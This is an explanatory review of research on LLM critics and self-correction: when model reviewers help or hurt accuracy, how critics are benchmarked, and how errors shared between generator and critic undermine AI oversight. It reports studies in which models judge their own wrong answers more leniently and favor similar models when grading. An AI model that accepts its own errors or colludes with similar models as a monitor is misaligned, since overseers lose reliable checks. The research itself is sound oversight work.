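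The least safe assumption is that the repair rate stays the same when a stronger generator replaces a weaker one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often set up the problem wrongly. Slips are easy to fix on review. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of reflection, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and made no further gains. If *r* in the example fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the break-even accuracy would drop from 83% to 67%, and the critic would make even the 70% generator slightly less accurate.

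Repair also depends on what the objection contains. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models whether their first answers were right, without revealing the correct ones. Even with perfect detection, accuracy was only 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when the models reflected unaided, and much of the gain came from leaving right answers unchanged. The models in the chemistry experiment repaired 80% to 97% of flagged errors because the checker gave them the correct value. When Polat and colleagues added a second detector that could only report that a value looked unreliable, just 46% of the flagged answers ended up correct.

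That second detector also shows why raising *d* is not enough. It caught about 95% of wrong formation energies, up from 19%, yet accuracy stayed flat or fell. For Claude Sonnet 5, it flagged 94% of all answers and 94% of the correct ones, so its flags carried almost no information about which answers were wrong.

How readily the generator acts on critiques also matters. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gave the same critiques to different models and found that some used them better than others, so *r* depends on the generator as well as the critic. The same is true of *b*. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, the same-model reviewer wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, but the generator kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong answers. At the measured rates, the break-even accuracy was about 76%. If the generator had changed all 18 to wrong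 answers, accuracy would have fallen from 52% to 43% instead of rising to 58%. Switching to a more compliant generator could therefore turn a harmless critic into a damaging one.

In Reitich's experiments, the rates of correction and corruption varied widely with which model saw the other's work. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its answers and corrupted 114 after seeing worked solutions by the weaker Mistral, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 answers and corrupted 10, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Neither model was acting as a critic, but a generator that reads a critique is in a similar position. Reitich also found that rates averaged over easy and hard problems could mispredict the result when the mix of problems changed, and he recommends measuring the rates on tasks that represent the intended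 use.

### More than one round

If all four rates stayed constant, repeating the process would move every generator toward the break-even accuracy. In the example, the 70% generator would rise to 74.8%, 77.9% and 79.8% over three rounds, while the 95% generator would fall to 90.8%, 88.1% and 86.4%. Both would eventually converge to 83.3%.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result for models that revise their own answers. They tested it by asking eight models the same questions over five rounds. The measured accuracy closely followed the predicted curves, and when they changed the starting accuracy, the models still converged on the same final value. The only exception in their theory is a checker that never makes a model abandon a right answer, in which case accuracy climbs toward 100%.

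Other papers have found that the rates change over successive rounds. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models flagged more of their wrong answers as the rounds went on, but they also rejected more of their right ones and ended up breaking more answers than they fixed. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar rise in harmful changes when models write free-form answers, whereas on multiple-choice questions they rarely changed a wrong answer. In both formats, accuracy generally stopped improving after one or two rounds.

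Detection may also fall in the second round, because the first removes the errors that the critic finds easily. The errors left are disproportionately the ones it tends to miss.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about critics rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is plainly true for some problems, such as finding a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can take a very long search, while checking a proposed route takes a single pass. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained small language models to tell valid routes from invalid ones, and the models learned to do so without learning to produce valid routes.

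*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that checking an answer is easier than producing one only because producing it requires a search. Anyone with a reliable checker can produce an answer by testing candidates until one passes. Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is the open question of P versus NP. This reasoning assumes an exact check. When the check only approximates quality, as it does for an essay, choosing the answers that pass will raise average quality without guaranteeing that any one of them is good.

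The advantage of checking can disappear for questions of fact, because someone who does not know a country's capital cannot tell whether a proposed answer is right. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on tests of knowledge. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions an experiment in which checking gave Qwen-2 no advantage on a set of factual questions, but argues that this does not rule out an advantage for facts in general.

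Checking an answer is sometimes harder than generating one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares a question with many acceptable answers to a large dartboard, which is easy to hit even if its edge is hard to draw exactly. A generator needs only one acceptable answer, but a checker must judge whatever it receives, including answers near the edge. There are many correct ways to write the averaging function from the earlier example, and a programmer can produce one in a minute. Confirming that someone else's long and unusual version never fails could take much longer.

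A critic needs only one fault, but must search to find it. The judge has the easier job, since it only has to test the objection. The argument that checking is easy is therefore a better reason to trust a judge to evaluate specific objections than to trust a critic to find them.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong without saying why

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured these abilities separately. They trained each of five models to answer questions, to predict whether an answer contained a flaw, and to write a critique naming one. Their main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They then put the three abilities on a common scale:

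- **Generator:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discriminator:** the quality of the better of two answers when the model's own prediction of flaws decides which is better.
- **Critique:** the quality of the better of two answers when the decision rests on how severe a flaw the model's critique identifies. Human evaluators judged the severity and disregarded invalid critiques.

If checking helps, the second and third scores should exceed the first. They generally did, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, the models chose better answers with their yes-or-no predictions than with their written critiques, which suggests that they could detect some flaws they did not put into words. The predictions also did better on a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and a reading test.

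Larger models wrote more useful critiques, but on summaries the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them stayed about the same size. Saunders and colleagues caution that the people grading the summaries missed some flaws. They also note that a discriminator can succeed by spotting superficial clues, such as a careless writer's style, without finding a flaw it could explain. Their models are several generations old, so the size of the gap today is unclear.

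Blocking an output requires only a yes-or-no verdict, but a generator needs to know what is wrong with an output to repair it. A critic may therefore detect errors often enough to be useful for blocking and still give the generator little help with revision.

### Errors that the generator and critic share

The formula uses a single detection rate, but a rate of 60% could mean that the critic has a 60% chance of catching any given error, or that it always catches six kinds of error out of ten and never catches the other four. The results are the same after one round with one critic, but differ with three. If the critics miss errors independently, only 6.4% of errors get past all three, compared with 40% if they all miss the same kinds. False alarms may accumulate in either case. Three critics that each wrongly flag 20% of right answers, independently of one another, will together flag 49%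 of them.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) expresses this as a limit. If 30% of outputs are wrong and 40% of those errors lie in a blind spot shared by a family of critics, at least 12% of outputs will contain an undetected error however many critics from that family review them. Lowering the limit requires a different source of evidence, such as a tool, a human expert or a model with independent training data.

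A critic that runs on the same model as the generator learned from the same data, so whatever made a wrong answer look right to the generator is likely to make it look right to the critic. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with medical questions about images. Six models reviewed wrong answers from all six, without information about which model had written each one. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how hard each error was to spot.

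Lu and colleagues give another reason to expect little from self-review. Newer reasoning models often check their work while answering, so the errors that remain have already passed one check by the same model. In their tests, Qwen3 checked its work in 96% of its outputs and Llama 3 in only 1% to 2%. Tanveer's same-model reviewer is not a clear counterexample, even though it caught most of the errors. It had a low threshold for objecting, which could have hidden any special leniency toward its own errors, and it never reviewed another model's answers for comparison.

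Using a different model removes only part of the problem, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models tested on mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

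These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they are not themselves miss rates. Suppose a critic checks answers by solving each problem itself. If it fails on half of the questions the generator got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the generator in 60% of those cases, it will approve 30% of the generator's errors. It will also object to right answers on questions it can't solve. Kim and colleagues observed both effects when they used one model's answers to grade others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones.

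*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models are, correcting for accuracy because two good models will often agree just by being right. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, the score rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Nine models then graded free-text answers from 39 others, and each gave higher grades to models that resembled it, after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

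Both studies rely largely on multiple-choice questions and on models released by early 2025, and neither shows that similarity causes the favorable grades. More recent evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could check whether AI agents' work met written criteria. Their mistakes overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. By chance alone, two independent checkers that were each wrong on 10% of items would share about 5% of their combined mistakes. The result also concerns errors in checking, so it suggests that a second critic would add something to the first, but not that either would catch the generator's mistakes.

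*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a developer needs. Among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer. A pair can score well either by failing on different questions or by giving different wrong answers to the same question.

Developers can also make a critic work differently from the generator. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate written programming requirements into formal logic, and compared pairs of translations in one language with pairs in two contrasting languages. When both translations were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time within one language and 21.9% across two. On a second set of problems, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using contrasting languages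 removed some shared errors but left most of them. The database checker in the chemistry experiment differs more from the generator, because its verdict does not depend on any language model's judgment. It can still be wrong. When Polat and colleagues had it check band gaps, an electronic property of materials, it flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental measurements that differed from the database's calculated values.

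## How well critics find known errors

The net-gain formula requires the critic's detection rate and false alarm rate, which a developer can measure only on outputs whose correctness is already known. Researchers therefore collect outputs with known faults, preferably along with correct outputs of the same kind, and have the critic review each one without seeing the labels. They then count hits, misses and objections to faults that don't exist. Stricter tests count a hit only if the critic names the actual fault.

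### Why a test needs correct outputs

Suppose a test contains 50 faulty versions of the averaging function and 50 correct ones. One critic objects to all 100. Another objects to 40 of the faulty versions and five of the correct ones. On the faulty versions alone, the first critic scores 100% and the second 80%, so a developer using that score would choose the first, even though its objections carry no information. On the full test, the first scores 50% and the second 85%.

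A strict prompt can make a model reject correct work along with flawed work. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge competition proofs that experts had graded. When the prompt demanded strict step-by-step checking, most of the models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by about 27%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of flawed proofs rejected and the share of correct proofs accepted, so a critic that rejects everything scores 50% however many of the proofs are flawed.

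Another safeguard is to test critics on matched pairs, each containing a correct and a faulty version of one item. A critic gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so one that always objects scores zero. *RPCBench* (2026) used 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, with one request in each pair based on a faulty premise. Across 11 models, only 24 of 4,400 responses to valid requests wrongly objected, but the models noticed just 49% of the faulty premises. Without the valid requests, the test could not have distinguished these models from ones that object to half of all requests.

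Correct items can be hard to find. Some source items that *MMPCBench* (2026) considered as valid inputs contained ambiguities or contradictions, although the original datasets labeled them correct. If such items stay in a test, a critic's justified objection to them counts as a false alarm.

### Planted and natural errors

Many researchers plant errors in correct work instead of collecting natural ones, so that they know exactly what is wrong. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct proofs and introduced errors into the steps that earn points under a marking scheme. This gave them more control over the type and severity of each error than using models' spontaneous mistakes would have.

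Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A planted error is often one small change to otherwise correct work and may contradict the surrounding text. A model's own mistake appears in text it produced to look right, and later steps may be consistent with the mistake. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers and discarded the first set of errors because the models found them too easily.

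Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones, because the person planting them can choose subtle faults or delete something instead of changing it. Litvak's later set included deletions, such as the removal of the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors. Seven were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, which leave no false statement for a critic to notice. Natural errors get into a test set only after someone has found them, so the set leaves out any that everyone missed.

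Litvak points out that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, or how common each kind is. A detection rate for planted errors therefore may not hold for errors in ordinary work.

### CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to help people check code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). OpenAI was already paying contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers for use in training, and wanted to help them notice errors they would otherwise miss.

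Most of the training data came from planted bugs. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to introduce subtle bugs, then described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They were also told to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The planted bugs made critiques easier to compare. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and they could struggle to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique had left out.

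The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each on a seven-point scale for overall quality and for whether it named the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or included trivial or invented ones. A *reward model* learned from these ratings to predict which critiques people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly, so the critic was rewarded for predicted human preference rather than for the number of real bugs it found. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

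Reinforcement learning alone produced a cautious critic. It made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could be less thorough on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, *Force Sampling Beam Search*. The procedure forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It repeats this for four rounds, which yields 28 candidate critiques, and picks the one with the highest value of:

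reward model's score + *m* × number of passages quoted

A larger *m* favors longer critiques, which find more real problems but also contain more invented or trivial ones. *m* works much like a decision threshold, and developers can change it without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. Their default produced about four comments per critique.

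CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

The gap was smaller on natural bugs, which came from code that a contractor had already marked down for a clear fault. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 62.8% of comparisons. This is the study's best-known result, and it measures preference rather than the share of bugs CriticGPT found. The natural bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find. Training on planted bugs also hurt CriticGPT's performance here, because it learned to overlook kinds of error that contractors had rarely planted.

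McAleese and colleagues also tested teams of one contractor and CriticGPT. The contractor started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of people working alone.

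This is probably because contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added new ones. The critic could search for errors, leaving the person the easier job of filtering the results. Overall, however, raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human critiques in 60.4% of comparisons, slightly less often than they preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone.

In another trial, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT had clearly found some errors that the first contractor missed, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first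 covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and its critiques may have influenced the contractors.

In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem worked, without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the comparison was uneven, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution and the critic had only one attempt to find the flaw.

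The study's two main test sets contained only code with known bugs. The researchers could count invented problems in critiques of faulty code, but they did not measure how often CriticGPT objected to correct code.

### RTLReviewBench

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both kinds of error on hardware code. Engineers use languages such as Verilog to describe how a circuit behaves, then simulate the design before manufacturing it. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one faulty, written to the same specification. In 97 pairs, the faulty module is a real failure by a code-generating model. Engineers planted the faults in the other 17. In simulation, every correct module passes its tests and every faulty one fails.

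Twelve models reviewed one module at a time against the specification, without running it:

| Reviewer | Faulty modules missed (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 3 | 2 | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 86.8% |
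| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 17 | 84.2% |
| o4-mini | 3 | 18 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 44 | 57.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 61 | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 36.0% |

Together, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. Llama accounted for about half of the misses. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemma each missed four faulty modules but rejected 2, 33 and 44 correct ones, respectively. On a test with only faulty modules, these three would have tied and GPT-4.1 would have scored higher.

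The false rejections occurred mainly because models misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements that were not in the specification, or treated legal features of a newer version of the language as errors. Jin and Chen found similar invented requirements in reviews of Python code.

For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a version with a fault planted by changing a single operator or value. The twelve models missed 5.6% of the real faults and 1.8% of the planted ones, so a test with only planted faults would have underestimated how often the models miss real ones. OpenAI's planted bugs were harder for people to find than its natural ones, but its contractors had deliberately looked for bugs that a critic might miss, and a person had already caught each of the natural bugs.

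Labels from simulation also needed checking. Mahmud began with 120 pairs and removed six in which the supposedly faulty module failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six had produced half of the apparent misses. The final set still included one module that was labelled correct but did not match its own specification, and all twelve models rejected it.

### Reasoning before the verdict

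Mahmud's standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by a short reason. An alternative prompt asked for the reason first and told the model to trace the circuit's behavior step by step. Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for three of the models that normally gave short answers:

| Model | Faulty modules missed | Correct modules rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 → 10 | 67 → 22 | 1.9 → 2.2 |
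| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 → 16 | 61 → 21 | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 → 4 | 44 → 18 | 2.1 → 2.8 |

Much of the improvement in the two GPT models came from a higher threshold for objecting. They rejected far fewer correct modules but also missed more faulty ones, and their discrimination (*d′*) improved only modestly. Gemma had the smallest gain in accuracy of the three but the largest in discrimination, because it rejected fewer correct modules without missing more faulty ones.

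Mahmud then tested the two changes separately on these three models. Putting the reason first, without the instruction to trace the circuit, raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. Adding the instruction while keeping the verdict first lowered it by about 1 point. Both changes together raised it by 13. A language model writes its answer in order, so an analysis that comes after the verdict cannot affect it. In 15 responses to the standard prompt, a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. With the reason first, all 15 verdicts were correct.

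Output order may not matter much for other models. Most of those that already reasoned at length changed little. Llama rejected fewer correct modules but missed more faulty ones, so its accuracy barely changed.

### Resampling one model or combining several

A developer could also ask one model several times and take the most common verdict. Mahmud tried this with five answers each from Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4, and accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five answers agreed for more than nine in ten modules, so a model that was wrong once was usually wrong every time. Litvak found that running the same model on a paper three times turned up no additional errors.

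When Mahmud chose three models from different companies on one part of the data and tested them on another, their majority vote was 97.4% accurate, the same as the best single model. The trio that scored best in hindsight reached 98.2%, about 15 points above the resampled GPT-5.4 but only 2 points above the resampled Claude Haiku 5.5, and the 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Combining models was therefore better than resampling a mediocre one, but much of that advantage may have come from adding stronger reviewers.

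Disagreement between models can also show which cases need another check. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules, and that verdict was right for 217 of them. Engineers could simulate the nine modules on which the models disagreed.

Litvak's results look more favorable to combining models. Together, the general-purpose models found 91 of the 100 planted errors, while the best single model found 71. But this total includes every error that at least one model found, and a developer who accepted every model's objections would also accept all the false objections. Litvak did not measure false alarms. The systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments, and the best one made 512 on ten papers.

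### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can reject a faulty module while pointing to a fault that isn't there. In one module with a faulty reset, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both objected to a legal language feature and never mentioned the reset. Mahmud had two models from different companies check the explanations for all 1,309 rejections of faulty modules. Both rated explanations from their own company's models more favorably, so a third model settled disagreements and a person checked the explanations judged false. About 94% of the explanations named the real fault, but Llama called 74% of the faulty modules buggy and correctly explained the problem in only 41%.

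Mahmud's results apply to single modules of 6 to 134 lines, reviewed without a simulator. Most of the designs come from an older public benchmark whose correct solutions may be in the models' training data. The models scored higher on these than on newer designs, but the newer designs also differed in size, so this does not show that the models had memorized the solutions. Nearly all the real faults came from one family of code generators, Qwen2.5-Coder, and a stronger generator might make errors that are harder to spot.

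### Mathematical proofs and scientific papers

The bias toward rejection does not hold for every task. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had models judge 888 model-written proofs at university level, which experts had marked as valid or invalid. Most of the models accepted too many invalid proofs:

| Critic | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
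| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 73.3% | 21.1% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 4.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 1.5 |

GPT-5.5 caught almost twice as many invalid proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but it also rejected almost six times as many valid ones. The two models were similarly able to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, but GPT-5.5 rejected proofs much more readily. Kong and colleagues rank models by a score that favors similar accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, so GPT-5.5 scores 76.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54.4.

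A model's threshold can also change with the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one faulty hardware module but accepted about half of the invalid proofs. Part of the difference may come from how Kong and colleagues chose the proofs. They kept only those on which repeated checks by another model disagreed, so the remaining errors were probably harder to find than usual.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether each critic's reasons matched the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched. Requiring a match lowered the eleven critics' rates by an average of 12.3 percentage points, which suggests that critics gave wrong or incomplete reasons for right verdicts more often on these proofs than in the hardware reviews.

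Scientific papers are harder to use as correct items, because even published ones may contain mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and had the critics review both the altered and original versions. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Longer instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's.

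Zubeldia and colleagues found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the original papers were clearly false. This measure counts objections, whereas the usual false alarm rate counts papers. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, made 106 objections to the 15 original astrophysics papers. Only about three were clearly false, so authors would still have had about seven objections per paper to consider.

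The overall share of clearly false objections was low, but it varied widely by kind of objection. Among the frontier systems, 3% of objections about general issues were clearly false. For objections about mathematics, the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

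## Experiments that add or remove a critic

Researchers can test whether a critic improves a system's final outputs by running the system on the same tasks with and without the critic, an experiment called an *ablation*. Removing the critic often removes other things too, such as an extra chance to revise, so the result depends on what the system does in the critic's place. It also depends on who or what scores the outputs.

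### Self-correction and sound checkers

Early studies of self-correction reported large gains, but some of them used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested models without that help. The models answered a question, looked for problems in the answer and then answered again, with no outside feedback. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or fell. This work includes the GPT-4 result that Reitich later reanalyzed, in which self-review lowered the score on school mathematics problems.

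Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) replaced the critic instead of only removing it in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*. GPT-4 worked on puzzles such as graph coloring, where it must color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In one version, GPT-4 also judged each attempt. In another, the judge was a *sound checker*, a program that accepts only correct solutions. For graph coloring, the program compares the colors at both ends of every connection. Accuracy rose substantially with the sound checker but fell on most of the tasks with GPT-4 as critic, partly because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions.

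The experiments also varied how much feedback the checker gave the generator. The checker reported only that an attempt was wrong, named one error, or listed every error, and the results differed little. Simply asking GPT-4 again until the checker accepted an answer kept most of the gain. The benefit on these puzzles therefore came from using the checker to decide when to stop, and the written criticism added little.

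That finding has limits. In the chemistry experiment by Polat and colleagues, the content of the feedback mattered a great deal. Also, most outputs have no sound checker, which is why developers turn to model critics.

### Adversarial Review

Adversarial Review, the method of Qiu and Gill, has a critic that examines another reviewer's work. It runs as follows, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role:

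1. The main agent writes the code.
2. A reviewer lists bugs and either approves the code or asks for changes.
3. A critic reads the code and the review. It says whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a new review. They continue until they agree, for at most five rounds, and nobody edits the code in the meantime.
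5. If the reviewer found no faults and the critic agreed at once, the process ends. Otherwise the main agent edits the code and a fresh review begins.

Qiu and Gill built the method in stages and tested each stage on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which runs the code against hidden tests. They also compared it with MARS, an earlier system in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth model, the meta-reviewer, combines their reviews into one decision.

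| Method | All problems solved (of 105) | Hard problems solved (of 57) | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 | 1 |
| Self-revision | 77% | 35 | 1 |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 | 2 |
| Two reviewers | 75% | 34 | 3 |
| MARS | 82% | 39 | 5 |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 43 | 3 |

In the paper's text, MARS has 85% and 43 hard problems, which conflicts with the table. The table is probably right, because only its figures put MARS five points above the simpler methods and three hard problems above the single reviewer, as the text also describes.

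The evidence for ordinary reviewers is weakest in the first four rows, where adding one or two reviewers made no measurable difference. Almost all the room for improvement was in the hard problems, since the unreviewed code already solved 46 of the other 48.

The percentages correspond to 81 problems solved without review, 86 with MARS and 91 with Adversarial Review. Because every method attempted the same problems, Adversarial Review's ten-problem gain over no review can be tested using the problems that only one of the two methods solved. By an exact test, the gain is statistically significant only if Adversarial Review failed on at most five problems that the unreviewed code had solved, a number Qiu and Gill do not report. A less sensitive analysis, which treats the two results as coming from separate samples of problems, gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1 to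 20 percentage points.

Adversarial Review's five-problem lead over MARS cannot be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if it solved every problem MARS did and five more, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Qiu and Gill also report no repeat runs, so we don't know how much the scores vary from run to run. The four simpler methods scored within two problems of each other, which suggests that the scores are fairly stable, but this is weak evidence compared with repeat runs.

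A bigger difficulty is that Adversarial Review adds extra rounds of revision as well as a critic. Qiu and Gill write that removing the critic turns their method into the single-reviewer one. But in that version the main agent edits its code once, whereas in Adversarial Review it edits again after each new review that finds fault. A cleaner control would keep the outer loop of review and editing and let the reviewer alone decide when to stop.

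Adversarial Review also used more tokens than unreviewed generation on every benchmark. For LiveCodeBench, Qiu and Gill estimated token use from the number of calls instead of measuring it, so the exact number of extra tokens behind the ten-point gain is unknown. The comparison with unreviewed generation also doesn't show whether a simpler method, such as majority voting, would have produced a larger gain with the same number of tokens.

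### False consensus in code review

The inner loop, in which reviewer and critic exchange text, can also review code on its own. Qiu and Gill tested it on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real proposed code changes with human reviewers' comments. GPT-5.2 decided which of a system's comments matched a human one. The F1 score combines the share of the system's comments that matched and the share of human comments that the system found.

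Here the critic lowered the score. A single reviewer scored 0.495, two reviewers 0.503 and MARS 0.501, but the reviewer and critic together scored 0.457. Qiu and Gill looked at individual cases and described two ways the exchange went wrong.

In the first case, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three vague concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug. The system then turned each point into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. The critic was supposed to filter the review but made it longer, and the score for this code change was 0.250.

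The other failure is the case of false consensus described earlier, in which the critic dropped a valid objection. The system scored 0.286 in that case, while MARS, whose reviewers never talk to each other, reported the same bug and scored 0.667. Because the exchange continues until the two models agree, either can end it by conceding, even if the other is wrong.

Their remedy was to change what counts as disagreement. The critic had been able to answer only "agree" or "disagree". Now it had to choose one of three verdicts:

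- **Agree:** the reviewer keeps every reported bug unchanged.
- **Disagree with evidence:** the critic cites code that contradicts a reported bug, and the reviewer revises or drops it.
- **Disagree with a concern:** the critic doubts a reported bug but cannot cite code against it. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the bug, or cite code that refutes it and drop it.

The new instructions also told the reviewer not to approve a change merely because the critic had called a worry speculative. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five results.

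This score probably overstates the benefit. Qiu and Gill scored the original prompt on all 100 code changes in SWE-PRBench, revised it in response to its failures, and then scored the new version on the same 100. They report no separate test set, and they did not revise the competing methods' prompts after studying their mistakes. The lead over two reviewers is only 0.03, with no confidence interval, and could shrink or disappear on new code changes.

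This objection applies less to the drop to 0.457, because the drop came before any tuning on these items. But F1 is also an imperfect measure of critics, because a comment that reports a real bug counts as an error if the human reviewer overlooked that bug.

### Repairing real software

Qiu and Gill's third test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects. An agent has to find the cause of each problem and change the code, and hidden tests check the result. Adversarial Review solved 75.2% of the problems, MARS 72.6% and the unreviewed agent 71.6%. The critic in this test followed the original two-verdict instructions, not the version that did best at code review.

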